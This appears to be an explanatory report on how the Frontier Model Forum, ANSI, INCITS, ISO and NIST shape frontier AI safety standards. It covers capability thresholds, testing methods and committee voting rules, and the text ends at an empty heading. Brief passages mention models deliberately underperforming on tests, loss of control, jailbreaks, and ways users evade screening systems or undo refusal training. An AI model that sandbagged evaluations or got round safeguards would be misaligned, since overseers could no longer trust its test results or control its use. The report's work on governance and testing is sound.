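# Industry standards bodies and AI safety: how the Frontier Model Forum, ANSI and ISO set safety practice

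## What standards are, and which bodies write them for AI

On 16 June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private non-profit that coordinates standard-setting in the United States, invited the public to help write a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The invitation, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to industry, government, universities and civil society. Apart from the chair of the committee in charge, the only supporter ANSI quoted was Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers.

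Standards bodies are organisations that write, approve or coordinate standards under published procedures. Most of them are private. Their committees set the dimensions of shipping containers and the strength of safety glasses long before they worked on AI, and some legal requirements for manufacturers began as standards that the manufacturers' own engineers helped to write. In an industry consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum, member firms agree guidance among themselves and need not follow the open procedures of a formal standards body. The Forum and the formal bodies now both work on AI safety, and some of the same people take part in both. The main objection to this arrangement is therefore that AI companies are writing their own rules.

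### Standards, laws and promises

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (IEC Electropedia, *standard*, 2013). Standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator makes them binding.

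Under this definition, a recognised body must approve a standard, so a paper from a company or a consortium does not qualify, even if its readers follow it closely. According to a note to the definition, standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Frontier AI has few such results yet. The Frontier Model Forum describes the science of assessing dangerous capabilities as rapidly advancing, and its own report on such assessments as a snapshot of current practice. A standard written now may require methods that become outdated, but until there is one, each developer has only its own policy.

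Consensus also has a technical meaning, which is substantial agreement reached after a committee considers objections. It does not require unanimity. The ISO and IEC definition, in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), requires the absence of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. ANSI's definition, which the Laser Institute of America quotes in *Z136 Consensus Process*, requires agreement from more than a simple majority of the directly and materially affected parties, and an effort to resolve objections. Suppose eight AI developers and a university agree on a draft, but a civil-society group keeps objecting. Under ANSI's definition, the committee can go ahead once it has considered the objection and tried to resolve it. Under the ISO and IEC definition, the outcome depends largely on whether the group counts as an important part of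 the interests concerned, which is a matter of judgement.

Unlike a standard, a law is made by a legislature or regulator, and a court or agency can punish people who break it. The official umbrella term "normative document" covers standards, codes of practice and regulations alike, as the Croatian standards body HZN explains in *Concepts, terms, definitions*. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it alone. A code of practice recommends ways of working, often for one trade or to help with one law, and does not have to go through a standards committee. For example, independent experts drafted the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

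A voluntary pledge is looser still. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and six American companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that its scope and enforcement were unclear on the day. Stan (2026) later reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Those control standards may be useful, but they will be standards only in the everyday sense unless a recognised body approves them by consensus.

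A voluntary scheme can also be hard to decline. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal framework for frontier models and expressly ruled out creating a mandatory licence. A legal commentary on Mondaq nonetheless predicted that taking part might prove close to compulsory in practice, because developers that declined would risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

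### Rules for working and rules for results

A process standard sets out how to work. Under food-safety standards for restaurant kitchens, for example, staff identify the steps at which food could become unsafe, decide how to check each step, and record the checks. A performance standard sets out what result to reach and leaves the method open. A bicycle helmet manufacturer can use any foam, as long as the helmet passes a test in which a laboratory straps it to a dummy head and drops it onto an anvil. The shock that reaches the head has to stay under a fixed limit.

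The usual complaint about process standards is that a kitchen can fill in every record and still serve food that poisons someone. Performance standards avoid that problem, but they need a good way to measure the result. The helmet test works because engineers agree on how to measure a blow to the head, and because helmets from the same production line are much alike. AI developers have no measurement as settled. If testers find no dangerous capability in a model, the model may lack it, or the testers may have failed to find the prompts and tools that would bring it out.

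This helps to explain why so much AI standards work concerns process. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews its work rather than how its product performs. The working title of the American frontier project, a framework for "managing unique risks", also suggests a focus on process. A company could follow such a framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model if the framework lets the company decide how much danger is acceptable.

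### The risks at issue

Frontier standards work covers a fairly narrow range of AI risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts deceptive content and biased outputs among the risks of frontier AI, along with offensive cyber capabilities, but the Frontier Model Forum concentrates on large-scale harm. Its examples of "capabilities of concern" in *Information Sharing* are the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

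With biology and cyberattacks, the worry is mainly that a model might give people the expertise they lack to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. With autonomy, the worry is that the AI system itself might act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot correct or stop, which researchers usually call loss of control. ANSI's June invitation gives biological and cybersecurity threats as examples and does not mention loss of control, though its wording does not exclude it.

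AI developers address these risks through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the earliest date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on such frameworks. By April 2025, the Forum counted 12 major developers that had published one. Many of these firms already had general policies for managing AI risk, but the Forum argues that frameworks are needed too, since conventional methods may not be adequate for the most severe risks, partly because developers have to prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged.

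A framework's effect depends largely on its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. For instance, a threshold might be the ability to give someone with basic training in biology substantial help towards making a dangerous virus. The developer tests each new model against that description and can release it with the usual safeguards if it falls short. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add protections, such as filters on biological questions and tighter security around the model's files, and hold the model back until they are ready. When a company writes its framework alone, it sets the thresholds, decides who runs the tests, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A shared standard could settle some of those choices for every developer.

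### Who writes what

ANSI accredits standards developers, which means it checks that their procedures meet its requirements for openness, balance, consensus and due process. It then approves their documents as American National Standards. As a result, ANSI's initials appear in the titles of many standards that it did not write. For example, the Laser Institute of America developed the laser safety standard ANSI Z136.1, and the manufacturers' association NEMA developed ANSI C12.7, though NEMA's name does not appear in the title. ANSI's approval concerns how the developer wrote the document, not whether a given laser is safe or an AI framework would prevent a disaster.

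INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is the accredited standards developer for frontier AI. The table lists it with the other bodies that matter most for AI.

| Body | Who belongs | What it produces | What authority it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Issue briefs, technical reports and comments to government | None over outsiders; its guidance is not a formal standard |
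| ANSI | Companies, government bodies, consumer groups, educational institutions | No standards of its own; it accredits standards developers and approves their documents | Decides what may carry the name "American National Standard"; represents the US at ISO and IEC |
| INCITS | Organisations with an interest in information technology | Draft American National Standards, including the one on frontier AI | ANSI's accreditation; its standards are voluntary |
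| ISO and IEC, through their joint AI subcommittee SC 42 | National bodies, one for each country | International AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator makes them binding |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies and committees of European countries | European standards | Members adopt them nationally; some support EU laws |
| NIST | None; it is a US government agency | Guidance, measurement research and early drafts for standards developers | No power to regulate AI developers |

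The Forum and ANSI have very different rules on who may take part. To join the Forum, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and commit to at least three years of financial support (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*). A university or a consumer group could hardly qualify. ANSI (2025), by contrast, requires its accredited developers to open their work to everyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers. Participants must still find the months of staff time that the work requires. The Forum's membership has been stable, and its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists representatives of the same six companies. Its *Publications* page shows 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, a faster pace than formal committees usually manage.

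The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, and companies take part through them. Their joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, sends its drafts to the national bodies for a vote (ISO/IEC, 1994). JTC 1's AI subcommittee, SC 42, dates from 2017, and ANSI serves as its secretariat, according to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026). ANSI also accredits the advisory groups that develop American positions for ISO committees, as it explains in its *Executive Summary* (2024). So ANSI, which approves American standards, also has a role in international ones, though it doesn't write either kind.

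CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, also work through national members. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, consensus builds in stages, with members voting at the enquiry and again at the formal vote, after which the technical content no longer changes.

Unlike the other bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US government. It wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* describes the center as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. NIST has also recently begun writing first drafts of standards. Under its Zero Drafts pilot, it gathers comments, writes a preliminary text and plans to hand that text to a standards developer, as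 ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) explains. The first draft, on public documentation for AI models and datasets, was open for comment until 16 September 2026. NIST can also act as a standards developer itself, since its information technology laboratory can develop American National Standards under its own *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025).

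The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch another standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

### From company practice to legal force

A safety practice, such as a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, usually starts inside one company, which writes it into its framework. The Frontier Model Forum can compare its members' versions and publish what they have in common as a brief or report. A standards developer can then turn that material into a formal standard. The INCITS framework, for example, draws on risk management processes that leading AI developers have published, according to ANSI's *Summit Tech Conference Agenda 2026* (2026). An auditor can check a company against the finished standard, and an accreditation body such as ANSI's affiliate ANAB can check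 the auditor's competence. A regulator may also name the standard in a rule, as American regulators have already done with numerous standards in other fields, according to ANSI. A customer may write it into a contract. In either case, ignoring the standard then has legal consequences. A practice can stop at any point along this route. Under ANSI's rules, outsiders gain a right to be heard, and to appeal, when work on the formal standard begins, but by then the draft may already follow the companies' own frameworks.

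## How the Frontier Model Forum turns company practice into shared guidance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The Forum's launch text, *Our purpose*, called for further work on safety standards and evaluations and described the Forum as one way for companies to do it together. That October, the companies named Chris Meserole its executive director.

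The Forum is a trade association with non-profit status under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities. Such associations may lobby for their members, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, this one does not. It does give the US government its views, and lists five written comments to federal bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, as well as testimony at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security in June 2026. US lobbying law generally does not count either as lobbying. Fortune (2023) raised the question of influence when the Forum launched, and one interviewee argued that policymakers, rather than companies, have to make sure industry advice does not produce lax rules.

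Member firms fund the Forum through fees. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when revenue averaged $500,000 per member. That is enough for a small staff to hold meetings and write reports, but not to test frontier models on any significant scale.

An operating board with one seat for each member firm oversees Meserole's work. Four of the six people on the December 2025 list work in policy or external affairs, including Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. Nobody on the board comes from outside the companies. The founders had planned for some outside influence, and at launch they promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds within months. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our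 mission* still described that board in the future tense, and the version online in September 2026 did not mention it.

### Members and outsiders

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum had announced no further members by July 2026. The best-known developers outside it are xAI, Nvidia, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Cohere, NAVER and G42 are also outside, although the Forum counted all three, along with xAI and Nvidia, among the companies that had published a safety framework by April 2025. Companies outside the Forum still join other shared commitments. In December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Nvidia had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI development alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

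A firm does not have to lead the field to join the Forum. For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer almost a year behind the leaders could therefore meet the capability test, and some firms that are not members probably could.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of the Forum's technical reports concern frontier safety frameworks, which many companies wrote because of a promise they made in Seoul in May 2024. At a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would identify severe risks, what level of risk it would not tolerate, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it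 could not keep the risk below that level.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, so the commitments spread an existing practice. The commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds. Six of the 12 developers with frameworks by April 2025 were Forum members. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted 12 after Google DeepMind had reached the third version of its framework, so developers with frameworks were revising them faster than other developers were adopting their own.

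The Forum reported growing agreement on the structure of frameworks but "significant variation" in how companies put them into practice. If one company tests a model with its refusals switched off and another tests the public version, both can report that the model stayed below the threshold, but the results will mean different things. The Forum argues that more uniform methods would let outsiders compare these reports, and it began its series of technical reports partly to support standards for this work.

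### How a brief comes about

The Forum's work on biology is the best-documented example of how it reaches shared guidance. It held bi-monthly meetings where safety staff from the companies and outside biosafety experts discussed how someone might misuse a model, how to test for that risk, and where to set thresholds. Three issue briefs drew on those meetings.

In December 2024 the Forum published a taxonomy of biological safety tests, which gave the companies common names for their tests. A brief in March 2025 sorted test results into those that developers should share with the public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. In May 2025 the Forum published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which describes an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities may call for more testing or stronger safeguards. A longer technical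 report on risks and thresholds followed in June.

The outside experts gave their views at the meetings, before the Forum published anything. Everyone else could comment afterwards, through an email address in the technical reports. The annual report describes no public draft, vote or appeal. An outside biologist who thinks a threshold is too high can say so, but the Forum can publish the threshold anyway. The member companies have more influence because their representatives make up the board. A company that strongly opposed a recommendation could probably get it softened, which may be one reason the Forum's guidance mostly describes what its members already do.

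### What the technical reports recommend

The reports describe a second round of testing for models that reach a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives the example of a model "substantially assisting" with the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second round, the developer tests the safeguards it has added and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

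That wording leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure without a model, and 25 complete it with one. A company could call that substantial help because the number of successes more than doubled, or modest help because three-quarters of the novices still failed. The Forum accepts that judging real danger from test scores is among the hardest parts of the work. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them can be difficult to set. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sees the same weakness in the frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says they have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over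 decisions.

#### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to test a model, each more realistic and resource-intensive than the last. The first is to compare its scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, the developer can reasonably infer that it is no more dangerous.

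A stronger model needs a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that would-be attackers usually lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, and testers check whether the model can provide it. Developers may compare novices who use the model with people who have doctorates. If the novices still do much worse, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains.

The most realistic method is to simulate the threat. Novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. This method does not depend on the experts picking the right bottleneck, but it takes longer and needs many more people.

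The report advises developers to check whether a model got a low score because it lacks the ability, refused to answer, or deliberately underperformed. It says they should consider testing a version that refuses less, because attackers can often get around refusals. The Forum also recommends some separation between the people who build a model and the people who assess it.

The report also describes what can go wrong. Developers often don't check whether a benchmark measures what they think it measures, and they score the same benchmark in different ways. A model that fails a test today may pass it next year with better tools. An attacker might also combine two models that wouldn't be dangerous alone, using one for ideas and the other for practical details.

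However, a developer can depart from all three methods. The Forum writes that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". This avoids locking developers into tests that quickly go out of date, but it also leaves each developer to decide whether its own method was rigorous.

#### Adding safeguards

*Frontier Mitigations* covers what a developer can do about a dangerous capability. The developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run a second AI system that screens questions and answers, or restrict who can use the model. It can also support defences elsewhere, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order. Because each measure has known weaknesses, the Forum describes layering several of them and testing them separately and together.

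Those weaknesses are serious. Much of the biology that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher, so filtering it out makes the model less useful. A modest amount of further training may restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove from a finished model. A few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse. Users can get past a screening system by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts or spreading it across several accounts. The Forum adds that the field cannot reliably measure how well alignment training has worked.

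The Forum leaves the final decision to the developer, which judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable given its release plans and the wider threats at the time. Two companies could follow the report, measure the same failure rate in their safeguards, and make opposite decisions about release.

#### Bringing in outsiders

Outside assessors can check a developer's tests, try different methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains when each might help. For example, if a model falls just below the threshold for autonomous AI research, an outsider could usefully rerun the tests behind that result. The report also describes obstacles: few organisations can do the work securely, Forum members often differ in what they want from it, and the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The Forum presents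 the report's contents as current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards".

Its central advice is that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". For example, a developer might be about to release a model that scored just below its biological threshold. If it hired one biologist for two days to read the test plan, gave her no access to the model, and concluded that further outside work would not produce a meaningful signal, it could still claim to have followed the advice. A developer that hired nobody could arguably claim the same, because the advice is about what developers "may" do. Even the open-ended tests meant to provide an independent check can involve company staff who are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessment.

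Some of this flexibility is justified because assessors may need to see dangerous information or a model with its safeguards removed, and a fixed rule could send either to an organisation that cannot keep it secure. The reports also help outsiders ask better questions. For example, a regulator who knows about threat simulations can ask why a company ran only a benchmark comparison. But the company does not have to answer, and the Forum's guidance does not require it to run the stronger test.

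### Sharing warnings

Companies also need to know about dangers that their competitors discover. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and concerning capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data. Threats include attempts to access a model without authorisation.

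The agreement is between the member firms, although the Forum's mandate is to build a channel that also includes government and civil society. If Google finds a way to make several companies' models give dangerous biological advice, it can use the agreement to warn Anthropic. xAI and university researchers are not parties to the agreement, so they would have to learn of the problem some other way. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell one another.

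The annual report gives no count of the warnings members have exchanged or the safeguards they changed as a result. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has improved safety. The Forum published a progress update on 16 February 2026 and, in May, an issue brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response.

Companies that share warnings also need to agree on which ones are urgent. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and help decide what to fix first. Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity scale developed with partner companies. The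 Forum's version may be based on that draft, which would make it another case of one company's practice becoming shared guidance.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme begun in late 2023. The four founding companies contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum puts the total at more than $10 million.

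Some of this money has paid for tests that developers can use directly. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus experiments. Many of its 322 questions include photographs or microscope images. Regulators and academic researchers outside the Forum can use the test too. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

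The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally ran the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum then took over the fund's management. The developers' association now manages money for research that may reveal dangers in its members' models. The resulting tests can still be sound, and anyone with access to a test can examine its questions. The greater risk is that the fund overlooks projects Forum members would find awkward, which would be hard to detect from a list of the grants it awarded.

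### What the Forum cannot do

The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements are the closest thing it has published to rules for its members. According to the Forum, applicants must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They must show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. They must also support safety research, including outside evaluations.

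These requirements exclude companies that have no safety process, but an applicant only has to show that a review could stop a release, not that one ever has. The requirements also include no audit of members after they join, no penalty for ignoring the Forum's guidance and no expulsion for unsafe conduct. A member could find a serious danger in its next model and release it anyway, and the Forum would have no power to stop the release or inspect the company's records.

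The Forum's bylaws may allow the board to remove a member, as many associations' bylaws do. But the board consists of the member companies' representatives, who would have to vote against a firm whose fees help pay for the Forum and whose information they rely on. An expelled company would lose its seat and its access to the other members' warnings, but it could keep selling its models.

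## How an American National Standard is made, and the frontier AI project begun in 2026

If a biologist objects that a threshold in a draft American National Standard is too high, the committee must consider her objection and tell her in writing what it decided and why. The Forum doesn't have to answer her if she emails it the same objection to one of its own thresholds. The committee's duty comes from ANSI's Essential Requirements, which every accredited standards developer must follow. ANSI (2026) asked developers to confirm by 9 March that they complied with the current edition, dated January 2025, and warned that missing the deadline could put their accreditation at risk.

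### From proposal to approval

ANSI accredits an organisation only if its written procedures include an impartial way to hear appeals. The organisation can decide many of the other details itself.

For each new standard, the standards developer sends ANSI a notice of the project, which ANSI publishes in its bulletin, *Standards Action*. Under the Essential Requirements, people have 30 days to comment on the notice. If someone claims in that time that the project duplicates or conflicts with another American National Standard, the developer has 90 days to bring the interested groups together to discuss whether there is a compelling need for the new one. The outcome is not binding, so a critic can delay a project this way but can't stop it.

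The standards developer also assembles a consensus body, the group that votes on the draft. It sorts the voters into interest categories and has to consider at least three: producers, users and general interest. For frontier AI, the producers would presumably be the companies that build the models, and the users would be the companies that build products on them. A university might count as general interest, which is for members whose interests no other category covers. Other possible categories include labour, insurers, regulators and the "directly affected public". That last category would suit people who never use an AI model but could be harmed by one, for example by a virus that someone made with its help.

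To keep the categories in balance, none should have more than a third of the members of a consensus body for a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other standard. ANSI calls these limits the historical criteria, and its Executive Standards Council can approve a different formula. If a category exceeds its limit, the standards developer has to seek members from other groups, but the rule on balance does not require it to stop work until it finds them.

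ANSI also forbids dominance, which means using superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. A single company could do this without breaking the numerical limits, for example by supplying the only people with time to write the draft. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing.

Once there is a draft, the public can comment on it. The standards developer must try to resolve each relevant objection and explain its decision to the person who raised it. If they still disagree, the developer must tell that person about the right to appeal and send the objection to the whole consensus body, whose members can then change their votes. Any substantive change to the draft also goes out for public comment.

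ANSI lets each standards developer propose its own voting rule, and gives one as an example. Under that rule, more than half of the consensus body must return a ballot, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be yes.

People who believe the standards developer broke the rules can appeal to it first and then to ANSI. They have to show that the breach harmed them. The biologist could argue that the committee had ignored her evidence about the threshold. She generally could not argue that it had read her evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion, although a standards developer may choose to hear such appeals.

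The last step is approval by ANSI's Board of Standards Review, which also receives the unresolved objections. ANSI allows some standards developers, known as audited designators, to approve their own standards.

### What ten AI companies can do on a committee of thirty

Suppose a consensus body has 30 members, 10 of them AI companies. The companies hold exactly a third of the seats, so the body meets the stricter limit on balance, which applies to safety-related standards. For other standards, they could hold 15 seats, since half is not a majority. ANSI describes the risks of frontier AI as risks to public safety, which suggests that the stricter limit should apply to the INCITS project, but ANSI's announcement mentions neither limit.

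| How the 30 members vote | Yes votes as a share of yes and no votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 AI companies no, 20 others yes | 66.7% | Passes |
| 10 AI companies no, 19 others yes, 1 other abstains | 65.5% | Fails |
| 10 AI companies yes, 5 others no, 1 other abstains, 14 others return no ballot | 66.7% | Passes |
| 10 AI companies and 7 allies yes, 13 others no | 56.7% | Fails |
| 10 AI companies and 7 allies yes, 8 others no, 5 others abstain | 68.0% | Passes |

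When everyone votes, blocking a draft takes 11 votes, one more than the AI companies have. They can still block it if one other member votes with them or abstains. Passing a draft is harder, because at full turnout they need 10 more yes votes. But if most of the other members don't return their ballots, the companies can pass a draft that nobody else supports. A university or small charity that joins the committee but can't spare anyone to read the drafts makes this easier, because its seat counts towards balance even though it doesn't vote.

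The seven allies in the table could be four firms that sell chips or computing power to the AI companies and three consultants who advise those companies. Under ANSI's rules, a consultant normally belongs in the category of whoever employs her or pays for her to take part, so one whom an AI company sends to the meetings counts as a producer. Her category is less clear if she earns most of her income from AI companies but attends at her own expense. ANSI defines a sponsor as an organisation that specifically funds someone's standards work, so fees for other advice don't make the AI companies her sponsors, though she may still have to disclose those fees.

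Chip suppliers are harder to classify. A standards developer may not create categories to get around the limits, but selling chips is a different business from building models. A committee could in good faith give the suppliers their own category, even though they would lose sales if a standard delayed the training of new models. If the committee instead counted all seven allies as producers, the producers would have 17 of the 30 seats, which is over both limits.

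The companies and their suppliers won't always agree. An AI company that already pays for expensive tests might like a standard that makes its competitors run them too, and a cloud provider that hosts other firms' models might want those firms to test them more thoroughly. A draft can also pass even if every AI company opposes it, as long as all 20 of the other members support it, which could not happen at the Forum. But the standard would be voluntary, so the companies could ignore it. A committee that wants companies to use its standard therefore has good reason to seek their agreement even when it doesn't need their votes.

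### Project 594202x

The American project on frontier AI is INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI describes it as a specialised framework for the "full risk management lifecycle", which would normally cover everything from identifying a threat to monitoring a model after its release.

The project belongs to the INCITS committee on AI, which also develops American positions for SC 42. The committee's chair is Rohit Israni, who runs CertientAI. INCITS's *AI* lists other officers from Google, Accenture and Microsoft. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a partial list of members, which includes Amazon Web Services, Apple and Nvidia, as well as NIST, the National Security Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. It also includes two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on risks to humanity's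 survival. Some of these committee members may have no part in the frontier project.

According to INCITS's *Apply for Membership*, any organisation or individual can join INCITS by signing an agreement and paying the fees. INCITS (2021) sets separate limits on voting membership for government bodies, academic institutions, consortia and other organisations, so the Forum might not have the same voting rights as Microsoft or Amazon if it joined in its own name.

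ANSI has not said who proposed the project. The Forum supports it. Meserole endorsed it in ANSI's announcement and agreed to moderate a session about it the following month. The framework also draws on processes that AI companies had already published. This would all fit a proposal from the Forum or one of its members, but the Forum could also have backed a proposal from someone else on the committee.

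The stage of the work is also uncertain. INCITS's 2021 procedures list approval of the project proposal as the first milestone, the initial public review as the fourth, and Executive Board approval as the fifth. In June 2026 ANSI called the project a new effort and asked for participants, which suggests it had passed the first milestone but was well short of the fourth. The milestones may have changed, because INCITS was taking comments on revised procedures until 2 January 2026.

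By December 2026 neither ANSI nor INCITS had announced a public draft, a ballot or a completion date. Neither had said who was working on the framework or which interest categories those people belonged to. The "202x" in the project number is a placeholder for the year of publication and indicates only the decade. ANSI requires standards developers to give the name, affiliation and interest category of every consensus body member to any interested party who asks.

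### The July summit

ANSI held its 2026 Innovation Summit in Denver and devoted 29 July to AI and quantum technology. It planned a panel from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, for the session on the frontier project. People from all three spoke that day, as did August Gweon of Anthropic. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) summarises the discussion without attributing views to particular speakers. Its main message is that frontier AI raises new questions but risk assessment is well established, so much of the work is adding AI to the systems organisations already use.

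This is only partly reassuring, because established risk assessment usually relies on records. An aircraft engineer can look up how often a part has failed and estimate how often it will fail again. No such records exist for pandemics caused with an AI model's help. The speakers discussed using capability thresholds and threat modelling in place of the missing data. In threat modelling, experts describe who might carry out an attack, what steps they would have to take and where they would probably get stuck. A company can then set a threshold at the point where a model would get an attacker past that obstacle, without knowing how likely an attack is.

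I think of this method's weakness as a lack of feedback.

When engineers misjudge a part, it fails in tests or in service and they correct the estimate, but experts who set a threshold too high may not find out until someone attempts an attack.

The speakers also discussed how to write a standard that stays useful as the technology changes. If the framework required companies to hold back any model that scored above 40% on a particular virology test, an auditor could easily check compliance, but the test might be worthless within a year. A requirement to run "appropriate" tests of whether a model helps novices could last much longer, but two companies could follow it and do very different things. A committee could get some of both advantages by putting lasting requirements in the main text and current tests in an appendix that it revises more often.

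Auditors face a related problem because a company may retrain a model or give it new tools soon after they have checked it. The speakers considered how conformity assessment would have to change as a result.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's zero drafts are meant to give standards committees a detailed text to start from. A committee that starts with a blank page can spend a long time deciding what to write about. NIST says people kept telling it that AI standards need to come quickly and draw on a wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. Those aims conflict because consulting more people takes longer, so NIST does much of the consulting before the formal process begins.

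Before writing a draft, NIST asks which topics matter most and publishes an outline for each one it chooses. Commenters don't vote, and NIST decides what goes into the draft. The standards developer that receives the finished draft can change or reject it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) explains that government agencies are one group of stakeholders among many in the American system.

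NIST offered four topics and chose two for the pilot. One is the draft on public documentation, and the other covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, told the Denver summit that NIST had released both drafts for comment. But NIST's project page, updated the next day, still had only an outline of the TEVV draft. The NIST AI Consortium, which has more than 280 member organisations, has a task group for that draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

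NIST has also published a guide to designing AI evaluations, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which is not one of its zero drafts. The framework was open for comment until 6 October 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments.

#### What the Forum asked for

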